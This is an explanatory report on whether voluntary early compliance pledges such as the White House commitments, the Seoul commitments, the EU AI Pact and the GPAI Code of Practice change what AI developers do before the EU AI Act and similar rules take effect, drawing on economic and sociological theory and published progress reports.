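# Do early compliance pledges change what AI developers do before laws take effect?

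## What an early compliance pledge is and which laws it anticipates

An early compliance pledge is a public, non-binding promise by a company to do some of what a law will require before any regulator can enforce that law against it. Since 2023 governments have collected promises of this kind from developers of artificial intelligence. The US government did so before Congress had passed anything to comply with. The European Union did so alongside its AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. The European Commission's *Recital 178* page carries the sentence of the Act in which EU legislators encouraged providers of high-risk systems to start complying voluntarily during the wait. (A high-risk system, in the Act's terms, is one used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, or built into regulated products.)

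Whether such pledges work involves three separate questions: who signs, whether signatories do what they promised, and whether they would have done it anyway. Signatories are unlikely to be a random sample of the industry, because a firm that already meets a standard, or soon would, gives up little by signing. This tendency is called selection. Follow-through is evidence that signatories did what they promised, whatever their reason. The pledge effect is only the part of a change in practice that would not have happened without the pledge, so a firm can follow through fully on a pledge that had no effect.

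OpenAI, for example, joined other companies in May 2024 in promising to publish a safety framework, which is a policy stating which severe risks a developer tests for, at what thresholds, and what it does when a threshold is reached. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), OpenAI's Anna Makanju pointed to the Preparedness Framework that the company had adopted the year before. The pledge therefore cannot explain why that framework existed, though it might explain later revisions, or the frameworks of companies that had none when they signed.

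Follow-through also varies in quality. Adoption is substantive if a firm changes what it builds, tests, releases or withholds, gives something up to do so, and lets outsiders check the change. It is cosmetic if the firm produces statements, policies or documents but leaves its practice as it was, which is easy to do when the promise is to publish a document.

### The four main schemes

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, which WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments anticipated a law that did not exist. Fortune (2023) described them as an immediate measure ahead of a longer push for legislation in Congress. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had said he would introduce a bill. The companies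 intend to keep their promises "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", according to the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023). Promises that mention particular models cover only generative models more powerful overall than the best models of mid-2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

**Seoul commitments, May 2024.** At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 16 companies, including all seven White House signatories, xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. This pledge, too, anticipated laws that were only hoped for. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher, said in the UK government's release that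 other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany the commitments. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the EU AI Pact to help companies prepare for the AI Act, chiefly for its high-risk and transparency rules. It presented the first signatories on 25 September 2024, and more than 230 companies have now signed. They range from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to Airbus, Porsche and Brittany Ferries, so many use AI more than they develop it. Anthropic and Meta are not on the published list. The Pact's terms suggest that it attracts companies already preparing for the Act, since the Commission accepts pledges of actions "planned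 or underway" and describes the Pact as a place for "front-runners" to test and share their solutions.

**EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models, July 2025.** The EU AI Act uses the term general-purpose AI (GPAI) model for a model that can do many kinds of tasks, such as a large language model. Thirteen independent experts wrote a code on how providers of these models can meet their duties under the Act. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before those duties began to apply. Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

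The Code is unusual in this group because its signatories promise to meet duties that are already compulsory in a particular way. In return, the regulator will focus on whether they keep to the Code, which makes enforcement more predictable for them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Code still counts as an early compliance pledge because, when the companies signed, no regulator could yet fine them for breaking those duties.

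The White House and Seoul schemes fit the definition only loosely. A company that signed the White House pledge in 2023 had no statute to measure its promise against and no date when a law would take effect. The two schemes also overlap. In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories affirm a list of practices that closely follows the eight White House commitments, from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to marking AI-generated images and sound. If Google or Anthropic improved on one of those practices after May 2024, either pledge could have been the cause, or neither.

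### Entry into force, application and enforcement

Large regulations rarely bind everyone on the day they become law. The transition period is the time between a law's entry into force and the date from which a given duty applies. It gives companies time to change their products and the state time to prepare for supervision. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that some providers were given four extra months to mark AI-generated content so that they could adapt "without disrupting the market". The European Commission's *Recital 179* page explains that the AI Act's dates were staggered so that supervisory bodies would be running before the main rules applied, and that the bans apply earlier because legislators considered the risks behind them unacceptable.

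Three dates matter for any duty. The text becomes law on the date it enters into force, and the duty becomes binding on its date of application. A regulator can demand information or impose fines for a breach only from the enforcement date, which may be much later.

The rules for GPAI models show all three. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties of GPAI providers, such as documenting their models and publishing a summary of the training data, applied from 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information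 on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

So for twelve months GPAI providers had legal duties but faced no fine from the AI Office for ignoring them. The office also chose to be lenient that year. According to the law firm Bristows, its position was that a signatory of the Code that had not yet implemented everything would count as acting in good faith. This period is useful for studying pledges because what a provider did then could not be a response to a fine already imposed, though it could be a response to one the provider expected.

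A duty that applies without enforcement still has some force. Legislators noted in recital 179 that applying the bans early could affect other procedures, "such as in civil law".

The table lists the dates of application as they stand in December 2026. The dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and a comparison of old and new deadlines by the law firm Cooley.

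| Duty | Original date of application | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain AI practices; AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for providers of GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency rules, such as telling users that they face a chatbot and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of output by generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
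| Ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | None (added in 2026) | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Enforcement of the original bans, the literacy duty and the transparency rules began on 2 August 2026, as did enforcement against GPAI providers. The original bans had by then applied for eighteen months.

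### Why the high-risk dates moved

Much of the AI Pact anticipates the Act's high-risk rules, which were meant to be the centre of the Act. These rules were postponed because the standards that providers would use to comply with them were late. The Act sets out requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. A provider that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming its system complies. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in a timeline since updated, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026, two months after the rules for systems such as hiring software would have applied under the original timetable.

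In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules until it had confirmed that the standards were ready, subject to a maximum wait. Parliament and the Council of member states rejected that mechanism and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In the recitals of the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, they also attributed the delay to member states' slowness in setting up the national authorities that would supervise the rules. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the Act's demands on high-risk systems as excessive and argues that the EU only gained time by delaying them.

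The delay changes what an AI Pact pledge involves. A company that signed in September 2024 was preparing for rules less than two years away. More than two years later, the earliest of the high-risk rules is still a year away. If signatories did less to prepare after November 2025, when a delay became likely, the deadline had probably been driving their preparations. If they continued as before, something else was driving them, though not necessarily the pledge. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A pledge to meet the high-risk rules early could therefore cover some systems that never become subject to them by law.

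### Why cause is hard to show, and what each kind of evidence can do

The effect of a pledge is hard to measure because signatories differ from other firms to begin with and the approaching law puts pressure on all of them. In an invented example, 8 of 10 signatories publish a safety framework and only 3 of 10 other firms do, a gap of 50 percentage points. If 6 of the 8 would have published without signing, the pledge accounts for 20 of those points and selection for the other 30, but nobody can observe how many would have. Comparing each signatory with its own past avoids the selection problem, but the law was drawing nearer over the same months and could explain any change. Firms that refuse to sign are under legal pressure too. Meta turned down the Code but, as Euronews pointed out, still had to meet the Act's obligations from 2 August 2025, so comparing it with signatories doesn't show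 what firms would do without the law.

No single kind of evidence solves all of these problems. Economic theory can identify which firms gain from signing early and what they would then do, which helps researchers interpret data but can't replace it. Companies' own progress reports describe internal changes that outsiders can't see and therefore can't easily check. Outside scoring applies one rubric to every company, but it is limited to what companies disclose. A high score is evidence that a company followed through, but it doesn't show whether the company would have acted anyway. Dated records of what firms published are better evidence of timing, because they can place a change before or after a signature, the date a law began to apply, or the first day a fine was possible. Product tests come closest to measuring substantive adoption, since a researcher can check whether a chatbot discloses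 that it is a machine or whether a generated image carries the mark its maker promised.

The remaining evidence comes from outside AI. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, had a two-year transition period that ended in May 2018. The record of that period shows how firms behave as a large digital law approaches, whether or not they have made a pledge. Older voluntary programmes in other industries have run long enough for researchers to compare participants with similar firms that stayed out. Of all these kinds of evidence, that comparison comes closest to estimating the effect of a pledge, but it is weaker evidence about AI developers because the firms, promises and laws were different.

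## Why a firm would pledge early, and what theory predicts

A firm that signs an early compliance pledge agrees to do things that no regulator can yet require. It may hope to avert or soften the law, to look more trustworthy than its competitors, to satisfy outsiders without changing its work, or to be ready in time. Researchers developed most of the theory behind these four explanations in other settings, such as factory pollution, hiring, and the running of schools and hospitals, so applying it to AI developers takes some guesswork. The explanations are still useful because they lead to different predictions about when a firm's practice should change, how a delay in the law should affect that practice, and whether signatories should differ from other firms.

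### Pre-emption

Companies sometimes cut pollution voluntarily when they expect a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain this as a way to deter people from campaigning for the law. Campaigning takes time and money, so if an industry improves enough on its own, a law would add too little to be worth the campaign. The industry then does less than the law would have required.

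How much a firm will do voluntarily to avoid a law depends on how likely the law is to pass. Suppose a law would cost a firm €10 million and has an 80 percent chance of passing. The firm should accept any voluntary deal that prevents the law and costs less than €8 million. If the chance were 20 percent, that limit would fall to €2 million. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled this kind of bargaining between a regulator and polluters. They found that with a single firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides, but a weaker threat generally leads to less clean-up. A government with little leverage can therefore still get an agreement, so companies' signatures are not evidence that they promised much.

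Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, is more pessimistic. He argues that governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition blocks stronger measures. These agreements offer firms modest technical help and good publicity. The White House commitments could be an example, since the administration had no AI statute to enforce instead.

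There are exceptions to the rule that a weaker threat produces weaker action. In a model by Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, an industry first chooses a level of voluntary clean-up, V. An advocacy group then decides whether to pay a cost, k, to campaign for a law. If it campaigns, the law passes with probability p and requires a clean-up of M, which is 0.5. On average the campaign gains the group p × (M − V), so the industry can keep the group out of politics by cleaning up at least M − k/p. Clean-up costs the industry the square of its level. Pre-emption therefore pays if (M − k/p)² is less than p × M², the average cost of doing nothing and risking the law. Setting k at 0.05 gives these results:

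| Chance that the law passes | Clean-up needed to prevent a campaign | Cost of that clean-up | Average cost of risking the law | Industry's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | Pre-empt |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.125 | Do nothing |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | Pre-empt |

If a law is 15 percent likely, a small effort by the industry is enough to discourage the campaigners. At 50 percent, discouraging them takes so much effort that the industry prefers to risk the law. At 90 percent, the law is so likely that the industry does nearly everything it would require, just to avoid the rest. This makes the pre-emption account harder to refute, because it would fit AI developers doing less as a law became less likely, and might also fit them doing more.

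If voluntary action prevents a law, every firm in the industry benefits, including those that did nothing. Segerson and Miceli found that this temptation to free-ride can make an agreement less likely when several firms are involved. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that must meet a joint target to avoid an emissions tax, and found that a subgroup of firms still has reason to take part. A firm might accept free riders if it expects the scheme to collapse without its participation. That expectation is plausible for one of a handful of leading AI developers, but much less so for one of the AI Pact's many signatories. Where pre-emption works this way, signatories should do more than other firms, because they are bearing the cost for the whole industry.

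Lyon and Maxwell also assume that the industry can't reverse its investment in voluntary clean-up, but a pledge is much easier to reverse. If legislators or campaigners simply trust a firm's promise, they may stop pushing for a law before the firm has spent anything, and cosmetic adoption is then enough to pre-empt the law.

The account fits the White House and Seoul schemes best, since they came before any law. It implies that whether companies kept the White House commitments should depend on how likely Congress was to pass a bill. The EU AI Act was already in force when the first companies signed the AI Pact, so they could only hope to soften its standards, guidance or timetable. Legislators did later postpone the high-risk rules, but the reasons they gave did not include companies' promises.

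Some firms may even want a stricter law. Innes and Sam (2008) list several motives for cutting pollution early, including encouraging tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. A large developer that already documents its models might gain if smaller competitors had to do the same. They also list attracting fewer inspections, which resembles the more predictable enforcement that signatories of the Code of Practice can expect.

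### Signalling

Customers and officials can't easily see how careful an AI developer is, and every developer has reason to describe itself as careful. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) analysed the same problem in hiring. An employer can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. Spence showed that education separates productive applicants from less productive ones only if the productive ones can get it more easily.

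In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive applicants 0.5, counting effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants would be left with 0.5 if they got the education and 1 if they didn't, so they don't get it. More productive applicants are left with 1.25 if they get it, so they do. The employer is therefore right to assume that the educated applicants are the more productive ones, and the arrangement lasts.

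If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice. Nobody would study at a cost of 1.5, and everybody would at a cost of 0.5. So an expensive signal separates the groups only if it costs more for the people or firms it is supposed to screen out.

A pledge that places no burden on signers fails this test because careful and careless firms gain the same goodwill from signing. Both sign, so an observer can't use the pledge to tell them apart. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" to mean how easily a developer can send a signal without taking the action that is supposed to accompany it.

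Signing may still be a costly signal if the firm would suffer for breaking its promise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described four kinds of costly signal in AI in October 2023. A developer can tie its hands, for example by publicly committing to test its models, so that backing down would harm it. It can invest in testing facilities, which is a sunk cost borne at the start, or undergo continuing verification, which spreads the costs over time. It can also spend money up front on something that may earn the money back, such as making its models easier to interpret.

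A bare pledge constrains a firm only through the damage it would suffer if someone noticed a breach. A careless firm gains by signing as long as the benefit exceeds the damage from exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure. For example, if exposure would do four times as much harm as signing does good, the firm gains by signing as long as it expects a less than one in four chance of being caught.

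Reputation could make pledges by the largest developers more informative than this suggests. Spence assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, but noted that more prominent participants can have one. Google and OpenAI signed all four main schemes, so if either broke one pledge, its later pledges could be less believable.

Meta turned down the Code of Practice and xAI signed only one chapter, which suggests that both companies thought a full signature would have drawbacks for them. The AI Pact looks closer to a signal that a company can send without doing anything new, because it can pledge work that it has already begun.

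A pledge could perfectly identify the careful developers without making any developer more careful. In Spence's example, education reveals which workers are more productive but doesn't make them so. If pledges worked the same way, signatories would be more careful than other firms, but selection would explain the whole difference.

### Decoupling

Economic models usually treat a firm as a single decision-maker. Sociologists have paid more attention to the gap between an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, policies and programmes, and its daily work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt much of this structure because society expects it, and that having it brings them legitimacy and resources whether or not it helps them do the work. When the structure gets in the way of the work, they keep it and let the work go on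 separately, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

In their account, managers leave the work to professionals and don't look closely, goals become vague ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"), and inspection becomes ceremonial. Outsiders such as accrediting bodies and government agencies often accept credentials at face value, because that makes for a more stable relationship than inspection does. An AI developer could decouple by publishing a safety framework and appointing a committee to oversee it while deciding on releases exactly as before. The theory applies most naturally where outsiders find an organisation's output hard to judge, as they certainly do with the safety of a new AI model.

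Meyer and Rowan also considered promises of reform, which are similar to early compliance pledges. They saw such promises as only a partial solution, because an organisation that says its proper structure is still to come undermines its current one. For example, a company that promises to start testing its hiring software for bias admits that it isn't doing so yet.

Decoupling need not involve dishonesty. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a company responded without coordinating across the firm, the response could be deliberate or unplanned. A developer's policy staff might sign a pledge in good faith without its engineers ever hearing of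 it. A broken pledge is therefore evidence of poor follow-through but weak evidence of what the company intended.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that researchers have concentrated on the wrong problem, which is organisations not doing what their policies require (policy-practice decoupling). They argue that organisations are under growing pressure to follow their policies, and that the more common and more serious problem is now policies that don't achieve their purpose (means-ends decoupling). For example, a developer might run every test in its safety framework on every model, at real expense and with outsiders checking, and the tests might still miss the danger. This would count as substantive adoption, because the firm changed what it tests, but it wouldn't make the models safer.

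Means-ends decoupling also makes later revisions harder to interpret. Bromley and Powell expect it to make internal structures increasingly complex, keep organizations in perpetual reform, and divert resources from core goals. A developer that revises its safety framework every few months may be learning from experience, or it may be stuck in perpetual reform.

Under the older, policy-practice version, documents should appear soon after signing because outsiders can see them. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in the same industry to have similar formal structures but quite different practices. For AI developers, that would mean safety frameworks with nearly the same headings but large differences in how companies test and release models. Practice should change mainly when a regulator can check whether companies do what their documents say, which for general-purpose models means August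 2026 rather than the signing date.

### Preparation, and the value of waiting

A firm may also sign because it will have to comply eventually and wants to start early. Delmas and Terlaak, in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, describe such agreements as a way for firms to reduce their regulatory burden, build new skills before their competitors do, and advertise their good conduct to customers. An AI company that starts early can spread the cost of hiring and documentation, and can find out which of its products the law covers while there is still time to change them. It may also influence the rules. While a standards body is deciding how companies should keep records, a firm with a working system can argue for a standard that resembles it.

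Waiting also has advantages. The rules may change, and a firm that built its records around an early draft may have to rebuild them. A firm that waits can also copy what worked for others. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a decision open, which is larger when the rules are less settled.

An invented example shows how a delay affects this choice. A company signs the AI Pact on 25 September 2024 and expects its high-risk duties to apply on 2 August 2026, about 22 months later. Complying early costs it €50,000 a month. Having tested procedures in place when the duties apply, rather than rushing at the last minute, is worth €1.5 million to the company. Signing immediately brings €300,000 worth of goodwill, which the company keeps even if it does nothing until the deadline. The delay to 2 December 2027 extends the wait to about 38 months.

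| | Duties apply August 2026 | Duties apply December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost of complying from the day of signing | €1.1 million | €1.9 million |
| Benefit of being ready | €1.5 million | €1.5 million |
| Goodwill from signing | €0.3 million | €0.3 million |
| **Result if the company signs and complies at once** | **+€0.7 million** | **−€0.1 million** |
| **Result if the company signs and waits** | **+€0.3 million** | **+€0.3 million** |

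Complying at once leaves the company €400,000 better off than waiting under the original date, but €400,000 worse off with 16 more months of running costs. The goodwill is the same in every case, so it is a reason to sign but not to comply early.

Companies didn't know about the delay when they signed. By the time it became law in July 2026, a company that had complied from the start had spent €1.1 million. Continuing would cost another €800,000 and bring the €1.5 million benefit, so it would be better than giving up. Pausing would be better still if the company could restart later without losing more than €800,000 of the benefit, which may be hard if the people who built the system have left. A delay should therefore affect companies that haven't started more than it affects those well under way.

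Uncertainty about what the rules will require can have the same effect as a delay. Even if the original date holds, a 27 percent chance that new rules would make early work useless is enough to cancel the gain from complying early. If the amended Act exempts a system already on the market, being ready for the high-risk rules may have almost no benefit to begin with.

### Where the predictions differ

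One company can have several of these motives, and may prepare seriously for a duty with a firm date while treating a vaguer promise as publicity. Different motives can also lead to the same behavior. If a signatory didn't change its practice after the high-risk rules were delayed, it may have been careful all along, or it may never have started preparing. Finding out which requires evidence of what the company was doing before the delay.

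The accounts are easier to tell apart in the year from August 2025, when providers of general-purpose models had duties but faced no fines from the AI Office. Firms that were preparing should have changed their practice by the start of that year, while firms that had decoupled should have had documents by then but changed little in practice until August 2026 or later.

| Account | When adoption should happen | Effect of a delay | Signatories compared with others |
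|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | Before a law passes, or while its details are still open | Usually less effort if the threat weakens, though more is possible | Signatories do more, and others free-ride |
| Signalling | Publicity at signing; careful firms had adopted the practice already | Little or none | No difference if signing is free; if it costs careless firms more, signatories are better, but they were before signing too |
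| Decoupling | Documents soon after signing; practice late or never | Documents stay, and practice doesn't change | More documents, similar practice |
| Preparation | Gradually, before the date of application | Firms that haven't started wait; those well under way may continue | Signatories start earlier, and others catch up by the deadline |

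## What companies report to governments, and who checks it

Every company that signs the AI Pact agrees to report after a year on its progress in preparing for the AI Act. By December 2025 the European Commission had received 105 of these reports, but it has published little beyond its own summary, which is too general to show what any one company changed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, publishes similar reports in full but doesn't verify them.

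### What AI Pact signatories promise

The EU AI Office (2024) drafted the pledges and, according to the European Commission, revised them after comments from members of the Pact's network. Every signatory makes three core commitments:

- to adopt an AI governance strategy that fosters the use of AI in the organisation and works towards compliance with the Act;
- to map the AI systems it provides or uses in areas that the Act treats as high-risk;
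- to promote AI literacy, meaning an understanding of AI systems and their risks, among staff and others who work with AI on its behalf.

Part of the first commitment is to use more AI, which most of these companies presumably wanted to do anyway. The mapping commitment is more useful for studying preparation, since a company can't prepare for the high-risk rules without knowing which of its systems they cover. But each company decides which systems to include. Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact* quotes Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, making the same objection to the Act itself: "Companies get to decide whether their systems are high risk or not."

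A signatory can add any of 17 optional commitments, ten for developers and seven for organisations that use AI systems. A developer might promise to build in logging, so that people can later trace what a system did, or to tell customers about a system's limitations. An employer might promise to tell workers when it uses AI in the workplace. Several of these commitments would cost money and change products, so they come closer to substantive adoption than the core commitments do.

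The pledge's wording makes a breach hard to prove. Signatories promise only "best efforts" on every commitment. They agree to map their systems only "to the extent feasible". All the optional commitments carry the same qualifier and apply only "where relevant in light of future obligations". A company that can't meet a commitment because of its place in the supply chain can promise to contribute to it instead. If a signatory has mapped nothing after a year, it can reply that mapping wasn't feasible yet, and outsiders have no good way to dispute that.

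The Pact also leaves out the part of the Act that matters most for the largest AI developers, the requirements on general-purpose AI models. In a footnote to the pledges, the EU AI Office says that codes of practice will deal with most of these requirements and that signatories shouldn't include them in their pledges. OpenAI can therefore use the Pact to promise to tell users they are talking to a machine, but not to promise anything about how it trains or tests the model behind its chatbot.

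Each pledge lasts until the relevant duties apply, so when legislators postponed the first high-risk rules to December 2027, they also lengthened the pledges. The first signatories' pledges will now run for more than three years, but those companies were due to report only once, after the first twelve months. The Pact gives the Commission no routine way to find out whether they kept preparing once a delay became likely. Companies that joined in spring 2025 were due to report in spring 2026, after the Commission had proposed the delay. Comparing the two groups' reports might show whether preparation slowed, but only someone with access to them could do it.

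### Who signed and who stayed out

The Pact began with 115 signatories according to Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*, or 116 according to Silicon Republic. It had more than 200 by May 2025, when *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* appeared, and more than 230 by December 2025. The Commission also cites 3,265 companies and organisations, but most of these made no pledges and joined only the Pact's network, which offers webinars and exchanges of experience.

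OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the AI Pact at the start. Apple, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral AI did not, and none of them appears on the Commission's later list. Meta's spokesperson said the company was "focusing on our compliance work" under the Act and might join later. Apple said it was working directly with EU authorities, according to a Politico report that Neowin summarised. Neither Anthropic nor Mistral seems to have given a public reason. *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI Join the EU’s AI Pact*, published by ETCentric, quotes TechCrunch's remark that Mistral was among the Act's fiercest critics, yet Mistral signed the Code of Practice ten months later. Absence from the Pact is therefore weak evidence that a company wasn't preparing, and if Meta's explanation is true, it was doing the same sort of work as the signatories without promising to.

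Some signatories had a commercial reason to join. The list includes Awesome Compliance Technology, the advisory and audit firm PwC, and the testing and certification companies DEKRA and the British Standards Institution. These firms can sell AI Act compliance services, so being on the list is useful advertising. They would probably also have understood the Act early without signing, which makes them a particularly strong example of a selection effect.

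### The Commission's account of the first year

On 15 December 2025, the European Commission held an event in Brussels to mark the AI Pact's anniversary and published a short account, *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025). According to this account, the AI Office had received 105 reports, all signatories had "initiated internal processes" to meet the core commitments, and more than half had gone beyond their commitments.

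The European Commission didn't say how many reports were due, so the share that arrived on time can only be estimated roughly. Reports are due twelve months after a company joins, so every company that had signed by mid-December 2024, at least 115, owed one. If exactly 115 had joined by then and none reported early, 105 reports would mean that 91 percent met the deadline. If 200 had joined, the figure would be 53 percent. The Commission said the remaining reports would arrive twelve months after companies join, which implies that nobody was late, though it didn't say so.

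The claim about all signatories is weaker, because the 105 reports can cover fewer than half of the 230 companies and the Commission didn't explain how it knew about the rest. "Initiated" is also vague enough to describe both a company that has classified all its AI systems and assigned someone to bring the high-risk ones into line with the Act, and one that has only held a meeting to discuss who should list its systems. Signatories had agreed to report on the "outcome" of their commitments, so the reports may well contain more detail, and the Commission could have published how many companies had finished mapping.

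The claim that over half went further may not describe anything signatories did that year, either. In September 2024 the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) had already announced that more than half of the first signatories had made additional pledges, including human oversight, risk mitigation and the labelling of AI-generated content. The December 2025 account gives nearly the same list. The Commission's overview page, *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, applies "more than 50%" to different activities: sharing training practices, helping smaller companies, and adapting tools that firms had built for the GDPR. It isn't clear whether the Commission counted promises, completed work or both.

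The European Commission reported that many participants had widened their activities or brought forward their compliance timelines, often because of exchanges with peers. This would be good evidence that pledges change what companies do if outsiders could check it, but the Commission named no such company and gave no dates. The exchanges may also have taken place through the wider network, which companies can join without pledging anything.

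The reporting also gave signatories some influence over the law. They commented on compliance and its costs, and the European Commission says this feedback contributed to the Digital Omnibus proposal, which led to the delay of the high-risk rules. The Commission doesn't say that signatories asked for the delay, though it lists the need for timely standards and guidance among their difficulties. Their advice may have been good, since companies that try to comply early are likely to learn which rules are unclear or impractical. But a company could give this feedback whether or not it had kept its pledge.

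None of these accounts describes an independent check. The Commission's pages offer totals, a short overview and a video of signatories' testimonies, but not the 105 reports. Lam (2026), who works on communications and AI ethics at Jus Mundi, a legal technology company and signatory, described the Brussels event in *AI Pact Marks First Anniversary*. She wrote that many companies had relied on their existing GDPR, privacy and cybersecurity teams. Using existing teams makes it cheaper to start preparing, but harder to tell new work from relabelled old work.

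### What one company published

Atlassian, a software company with over 13,000 staff, was one of the first signatories and published its report. Atlassian's *From Pledges to Practice* describes the company's work on the three core pledges and two optional ones, which were to explain its AI products to customers and to make clear to users when they are dealing with AI.

Atlassian says it has completed more than 175 internal reviews of AI products and uses. Staff must complete a review before they can access large AI models through a central gateway. If a project might count as high-risk under the Act, the reviewers work with the team to change it so that it doesn't. The company has also added a section to its usage policy telling customers not to use its AI products for high-risk purposes, and built filters that block some prohibited requests.

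If the report is accurate, this is substantive adoption, because the reviews change what teams build. They also help companies avoid the high-risk rules rather than prepare to meet them. That is a legitimate response to the Act, and perhaps a common one, but a count of companies ready for the high-risk rules would leave out this part of the law's effect.

The evidence for a pledge effect is weaker. Atlassian published the principles behind its reviews in 2023, the year before it signed the pledge. Its staff training programme grew "year-over-year", but the company doesn't say how much of the growth came after September 2024. Roughly 90 percent of participants said the programme had improved their understanding, which measures satisfaction more than skill. In a post announcing the report, Atlassian (2025) said participating in the pledge had prompted it to examine its existing programmes.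 The pledge may therefore have caused the review and the public report without causing most of the work they describe.

Outsiders can read Atlassian's usage policy and try its filters, but they can't tell how thorough the 175 reviews were, how often a reviewer stopped a project, or whether teams ignored the advice. Atlassian chose to publish its report, so its practices are probably better than those of a typical signatory.

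### Training staff, from promise to legal duty

The Commission singled out AI literacy as an area of strong progress, with companies running awareness campaigns and tailored training. It was also the first core commitment to become law, on 2 February 2025, a little over four months after the first companies signed. Companies were therefore already legally required to ensure AI literacy for about eight months of the year they reported on, though no authority could yet enforce the requirement.

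Training also benefits companies in other ways. According to Lam, participants at the Brussels event discussed London School of Economics research that found employees using AI tools saved about five hours a week without training and eleven with it. A company that believed those figures would train its staff without a pledge or a law. To separate the pledge's effect from these other causes, researchers would at least need to know what training signatories introduced between September 2024 and February 2025, and what similar companies outside the Pact did in the same months.

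The duty then became weaker. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to remove it from companies and have governments encourage AI literacy instead. The European Parliament rejected this in March 2026 and kept the duty in a softer form, according to Cuatrecasas. Since July 2026 companies have had to take measures to support AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a "sufficient level", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). A&O Shearman (2026), another law firm, calls this an obligation of means, meaning that the law requires an effort but not a particular result.

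The amended duty is close to what AI Pact signatories promised in 2024, which was to "promote" AI literacy. A signatory that kept its pledge may have little more to do. But unlike the pledge, even a soft legal duty gives companies a reason to keep records, because an authority can ask for evidence that they complied.

### The public reports under the Hiroshima code

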